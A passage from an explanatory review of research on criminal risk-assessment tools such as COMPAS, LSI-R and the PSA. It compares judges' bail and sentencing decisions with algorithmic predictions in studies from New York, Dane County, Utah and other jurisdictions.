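In the two LSI-R groups, some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests. Others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of the LSI-R's ten domains, such as work, friends and drinking. Lin and colleagues then ranked everyone by predicted risk and counted how many of the people who reoffended were in the riskier half. A random ranking would find 50% of them. With the fuller descriptions and no feedback, the results were these:

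| Group | Base rate | Participants | LSI-R | Fitted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,954 probationers in a southwestern state | 9% returned to prison | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state | 29% rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |

The southwestern result is much stronger evidence for the LSI-R than the midwestern one. The LSI-R's lead over the participants was about 28 of the roughly 176 people who returned to prison in the southwestern group, and four or five of about 90 in the smaller midwestern group. The southwestern data come from the study of federal probationers by Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues, which did not count returns to state prison.

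With only age, sex and past arrests, participants generally ranked people about as well as the regression did. In this experiment, fuller descriptions improved the regression's ranking but barely affected how well participants ranked people, although Holsinger and colleagues had suggested that details about work, family and friends might lead people to very different predictions.

But every added fact was relevant to risk and already sorted into the LSI-R's domains. Real files also contain contradictory and irrelevant material, which could make people's predictions worse.

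The studies also disagree partly because they measured accuracy differently. Dressel and Farid calculated an AUC of 0.71 from the combined votes of 20 people, slightly above COMPAS's 0.70. Lin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each participant and averaged the results. Combining votes cancels out some individual mistakes, so Dressel and Farid's method favours people more. Lin and colleagues also don't report how errors differed by race, so readers can't tell whether the LSI-R's better ranking came with a smaller racial gap in errors than the participants had.

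Dressel and Farid did not accept that feedback made their experiment unrealistic. Farid told Scientific American, in *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that judges, prosecutors and probation officers build up knowledge over years, which the online recruits lacked. That is a fair criticism of both experiments, since neither set out to test professionals. But people get better at predicting through experience only if they find out how their predictions turned out, and judges rarely do. Lin and colleagues suggest having judges record their own risk estimates and sending them regular reports on the results. They expect this to correct overestimates of risk more easily than poor ranking of defendants by risk.

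Dressel also argued that being slightly better than people is too low a standard for a tool that can help keep someone in jail. Her objection is reasonable, given accuracies of about 65% for COMPAS and 70% for the LSI-R, but it favours unaided judges only if they are more accurate than the recruits.

### Judges in New York City

Judges' decisions depend on more than their predictions. A judge may expect a defendant to miss court and still release them because the charge is minor or they would lose their job in jail. If the defendant then misses court, the judge's prediction was right. Comparing a model with judges therefore requires some way to separate poor predictions from different priorities.

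The selective labels problem is just as serious here. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict missed court dates, the risk that New York judges are supposed to consider, and used the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random.

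Suppose two judges see similar defendants on average, but the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and the strict judge releases 80. The researchers can use the model to pick the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, treat those ten as jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. Because everyone in both groups was actually released, the researchers do not have to guess how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

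This method can only test a model that jails more people than the lenient judge. To simulate a policy for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missed court dates, though arrests for violence and other offences also fell.

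The estimates are optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the records. They also depend on judges following the model every time. Even so, gains this large leave considerable room for error, and the comparison between lenient and strict judges depends much less on the assumption that judges had no such reasons. The working-paper version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), reported similar results in national data.

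The researchers also found that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Arnold and colleagues found a racial gap in an algorithm for the same city, but the two findings are compatible because an algorithm can have such a gap and still improve on the judges it would replace.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, to see where the judges went wrong. They concluded that judges often mistook noise for a signal. For example, a defendant's manner during a hearing of a few minutes could influence a judge even if it does little to predict whether that person will return to court.

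The New York result is weaker evidence for the PSA or COMPAS, because the model was more complex than either and was trained on the city's own records. A later trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers compare judges directly with the PSA alone.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that prediction is very hard even for experienced judges, since people in general reason poorly about probabilities. Judges also differ from one another. In a separate paper reported by Courthouse News, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because this is a minimum, some of the other 80% may make such mistakes too.

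## What happened when courts gave judges the scores

Judges normally keep the final decision when a court adopts a risk instrument, so the scores can affect defendants only by changing what judges do. Researchers have studied whether judges change their decisions in randomised trials of the PSA in Wisconsin and Utah, and in courts elsewhere that introduced scores on a known date. Judges usually moved somewhat towards the recommendations, but in several places they soon moved back. In the Wisconsin trial, researchers found no effect on new arrests, missed court dates, time in jail or racial disparities.

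### Biased scores and biased decisions

An unbiased score can still lead to biased decisions. Suppose an instrument is equally accurate for Black and White defendants and recommends release for 80 of every 100 in each group. Judges release all 80 of the White defendants recommended for release but only 60 of the 80 Black defendants, and they detain everyone not recommended for release. The release rate is then 80% for White defendants and 60% for Black defendants, though a validation study would find no racial bias in the instrument.

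A biased score, such as one that overstates Black defendants' risk, can also do little harm if judges give it little weight. A judge who ignored the scores altogether would leave the court's existing disparities unchanged.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City arose because judges treated White and Black defendants who posed the same risk differently. Differences in risk explained the rest. To find out whether a score narrows or widens such a gap, researchers have to compare similar cases that judges decided with and without the score.

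### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, began using the PSA in 2017, partly because of concern about racial disparities. About 5% of its residents were Black, while local campaigners cited figures putting the Black share of its jail population at 48%. The county agreed to let Harvard's Access to Justice Lab test the instrument.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), a clerk numbered each case in order of arrival. The judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It gave the PSA scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation from the county's decision-making framework (DMF). Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the two groups of cases differed only by chance. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the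 arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results. The printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations, as in these cases with a new criminal activity (NCA) score of 5:

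| Decision at an NCA score of 5 | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (no money up front) | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Signature bonds fell by 13 percentage points, and low cash bail made up nearly all of the difference. The county's framework recommended cash bail for anyone with an NCA score of 5, but judges who had the printout still went against that recommendation 45% of the time.

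The change in decisions had no measurable effect on defendants. Across all scores, 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% of the others. The two groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the trial, covered the first year of cases. Greiner and colleagues found no significant racial differences between the two groups of cases on fairness measures that included the false positive and false negative rates of judges' decisions. They also found that bail varied much less in type and amount when judges had the printout. More consistent bail has some value to defendants even if it doesn't prevent any crime, because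 the outcome depends less on which judge they face.

The counts that Imai and colleagues published from the same first year show what happened by race:

| | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White defendants | 27% (122 of 447) | 26% (116 of 441) |
| White defendants | 23% (116 of 496) | 25% (127 of 507) |

The gap shrank from about 4 percentage points to about 1, but chance could easily produce a change of that size in groups this small. The gap between men and women grew, even though the PSA does not use sex as a factor. Cash bail fell from 21% to 16% for women and rose from 26% to 28% for men. Imai and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence.

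Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why giving judges the scores had no effect on outcomes. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail itself made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or be arrested on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either decision.

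If the second explanation is right, the trial was very unlikely to find an effect. For every 100 defendants with an NCA score of 5, the printout led judges to set cash bail for about 13 more. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, the extra bail orders prevented fewer than one new arrest or missed court date. A more accurate instrument would not help much either, because bail decisions would still change the behaviour of very few people. Dobbie and Yang's finding that detention sharply reduced missed court dates is consistent with the estimate, because some defendants given low cash bail pay it and go free.

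Dane County planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results appeared, according to a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Were the judges right more often?

Judges could make better decisions with the PSA even if the overall arrest rate stayed the same, for example by setting cash bail for fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

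They counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested on a signature bond. They divided each count by the total number of cases, so the resulting rates differ from the false positive and false negative rates used in the COMPAS dispute.

False positives, meaning unnecessary cash bail, are hard to count because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The trial gets around this selective labels problem through random assignment, which means that about the same share of people in each group would have stayed free of arrest on a signature bond. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was unnecessary. If the share correctly given a signature bond is one percentage point higher in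 one group, the share unnecessarily given cash bail must therefore be about one point lower.

The 2020 paper's counts come from a slightly earlier version of the same data and show how the method works:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | up 0.7 points |
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | down 1.1 points |
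| Unnecessary cash bail (false positive) | not observable | not observable | down 0.7 points |

By this simple calculation, the total error rate fell by less than 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Using a more refined method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in either kind of error, overall or among White, non-White, male or female defendants.

One reason is that the printout did not change many decisions. It raised the rate at which judges agreed with the recommendation by only 5.6 percentage points, and they still disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. In a 2018 survey summarised by APPR, though, 79% of judges said that the PSA "always" or "often" informed their decisions. A judge can consider the PSA and still reach the same decision in most cases, because the judge already knows the charge and much of the record.

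Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation automatically. No court had done this, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but the recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions. This was true for defendants as a whole, for men, and for non-White defendants, for whom total errors would also have been higher. The results for White defendants and for women were unclear.

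Whether judges or automatic recommendations are better depends partly on how bad each error is. The judges were clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the automatic recommendations were not clearly better at any ratio. The estimates that Chouldechova cites treat a false negative (here, a release followed by an arrest) as the worse error, so they fall below 1.78, where the data were inconclusive. Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent would probably prefer the judges, at least where cash bail means jail.

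This is consistent with the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model outperformed judges at the same release rate. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, so they would be expected to produce more false positives. A more lenient local framework would have produced fewer false positives from the same PSA scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the same facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA recommendations, its choices would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. For Llama 3, this was true in every group they examined. Llama 3 had less information than the judges because it was not given the police account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments. The test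 covered one model with one set of instructions and is not evidence about the much more capable models available now.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a rule about when to show judges the recommendation. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Even this would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA. Because all these figures come from interim data, they present them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results.

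### The trial in Utah

The Utah trial was much larger, with 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Imai and colleagues report the results in *Triage Score*. The researchers randomly decided whether each defendant's judge would see the PSA, and kept the same assignment if police arrested the defendant again. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

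Utah judges made the first decision on bail from a file, without a hearing. The file held the charges, the officer's sworn statement, any criminal record the judge chose to look up and, for half of the defendants, the PSA. One might expect a score to matter more here than at a hearing, where the judge also listens to two lawyers.

| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
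| PSA recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The PSA recommended release in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who had not seen the recommendation set cash bail for 80% of those defendants, compared with 72% for judges who had seen it. Overall, the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

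Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, so the PSA pushed them towards release. In Dane County, where judges were more lenient than the recommendations, high scores pushed them towards cash bail. A county can't predict from another county's experience whether the PSA will increase or reduce release unless it also compares how strict the judges and the local frameworks are.

Based on the published percentages, police rearrested roughly 16% of defendants within two years when judges had not seen the PSA and roughly 17% when they had. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the additional releases came with no clear increase in arrests.

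Imai and colleagues' main argument is that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates how likely someone is to be arrested if released without bail, but the judge needs to know how much bail would reduce that likelihood. Two defendants who each have a 30% chance of arrest if released without bail would get the same score, even if cash bail would lower one person's chance to 10% and leave the other's unchanged.

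They divide defendants into four groups:

| | No arrest with cash bail | Arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrest if released** | Safe | Backlash |
| **Arrest if released** | Preventable | Hopeless |

A high risk score means a defendant is probably in the bottom row, but bail makes arrest less likely only for people in the "preventable" group. For the "backlash" group, bail causes the arrest, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. In Dane County, the preventable group was the 5% of people who would respond to bail.

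Each defendant receives only one decision, so nobody can observe which group a person belongs to. Imai and colleagues instead estimate averages, assuming they have all the information the judges used. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files the judges worked from. The paper presents a way to evaluate decisions but no instrument that a court could use.

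The results depend heavily on a value judgment about how harmful cash bail is. The more weight that harm is given, the better decisions made with the PSA look, because they were more lenient on average. Someone who thinks cash bail does little harm could prefer the decisions judges made without the PSA, even with the same data.

### Scores that judges stopped following

In Kentucky, Texas and Virginia, researchers compared decisions before and after courts introduced scores. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but they can let researchers follow judges for longer.

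Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011, two years before it adopted the PSA. According to APPR's summary of *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson found that judges released more low-risk people without money bail but fewer high-risk people. The overall release rate therefore rose only slightly, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for different regional trends.

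A large Texas county introduced risk assessment overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases just before and after the change. Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were signs that non-violent crime did. The comparison is convincing for the first weeks because little else is likely to have changed overnight.

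Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores at sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. These changes did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores. They may have known that young people are more likely to reoffend but considered them less to blame, in which case their leniency was not a mistake in prediction.

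Judges may return to old habits at the pretrial stage because they are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but can't find out which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. The Dane County results are an average across 30 months of cases, so they may not show a stronger effect in the first weeks.

### Which recommendations judges override

When judges override a risk score selectively, their overrides can affect racial disparities more than the score itself does. Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that they did so more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk White defendants. Judges in counties with larger White populations also changed their practice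 more after the law, which widened the statewide racial gap. This may partly explain why Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends.

Some overrides improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Banning overrides would therefore prevent some good decisions as well as a larger number of bad ones.

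The most detailed recent figures on race come from New York City, where the release assessment predicts only whether a person will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended unconditional release for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of White defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

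For violent felonies, where nearly every charge allows bail, the assessment recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of White ones. Judges treated the people it recommended very differently:

| Violent felony cases recommended for release | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

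Most of the others were released under supervision, at similar rates for Black and White defendants. The two groups therefore differed mainly in how often they received unconditional release rather than bail.

Controlling for criminal history, housing, charge severity and other facts reduced the gap in release from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail from 15 to 6. Goh and colleagues argue that judges gave too much weight to old convictions and unstable housing, which the assessment had already counted. This criticism is strong if judges only have to consider whether someone will return to court, which is the main question under New York law. But the law also requires judges to consider other facts, including whether the alleged offence caused serious harm.

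The remaining 9 points are not necessarily all due to race. The data combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping in a single category, so the researchers could not fully adjust for what people were accused of. The type of charge mattered, since judges followed the release recommendation in 48% of violent felony assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases.

Goh and colleagues also cite a validation study. Among people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for release and then released, 92% attended every court date. That figure excludes people whom judges did not release, who might have attended less reliably. Even so, judges released without conditions only 39% of defendants who had violent felony charges and the best possible score. In the validation study, 96% of people with that score, across all charges, attended every date.

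"Override" may be a misleading word for the New York decisions that departed from the recommendation, because Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the assessment. Some judges may have ignored it and agreed or disagreed with it by coincidence. Similar recommendations for Black and White defendants did not lead to similar decisions, but the study had no comparison group of cases without the assessment, so it can't show whether the racial gap would have been larger or smaller without the tool.

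### Before-and-after studies of reforms

Supporters of the PSA often cite counties and states where more people were released before trial and arrests did not rise after they adopted it. But these places usually changed several things at once. APPR, which promotes the PSA, acknowledges that most studies of these places have not isolated the PSA's effect on outcomes or racial disparities.

Around the time Dane County adopted the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing, expanded text-message reminders of court dates, reduced drug testing and replaced some arrests with citations. If missed court dates had fallen after 2017, a before-and-after study could not have separated the PSA's effect from that of the reminders. The randomised trial could isolate the PSA's effect because the other changes affected odd-numbered and even-numbered cases alike.

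New Jersey introduced the PSA in January 2017 as part of a reform that almost eliminated money bail. Police also issued more summonses instead of making arrests that lead to custody. The number of people in jail fell from 15,006 in 2012, more than four years before the reform, to 8,482 in 2018. Together, these changes left far fewer people of every race in jail, but Black people still made up 55% of the jail population.

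Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people before trial after it adopted the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the biggest change in release conditions occurred at the first hearing before a magistrate, which took place before staff had completed the PSA, so the scores could not have directly influenced those decisions. The researchers suggest that adopting the PSA had changed the county's attitude towards release, which would be an effect of the reform but not of the PSA's predictions.

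Results looked better still in Lucas County, Ohio, where missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new arrests from 20% to 15% after the county adopted the PSA in 2015. But police also booked almost 1,600 fewer people into jail each year, and the drop was in lower-level charges. The mix of people released therefore changed, which could have changed both rates even if judges had never seen a score.

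The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Lucas County during reforms that included diversion to treatment as well as a risk assessment tool. Recidivism for felonies fell from 18% to 13% there and from 23% to 6% in New Orleans, the other place in the study. Jail bookings fell in both places, but people of colour remained twice as likely as White people to face jail time.

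Yakima County, Washington, had a more encouraging result on race. The overall release rate rose from 53% to 73%, and the rate for Hispanic defendants rose from 49% to 75%. The rate for White defendants did not change significantly. The study compared only 250 cases before the reform with 250 after it. Judges had also moved away from requiring money up front, which could have freed many people who could not afford bail, regardless of their PSA scores.
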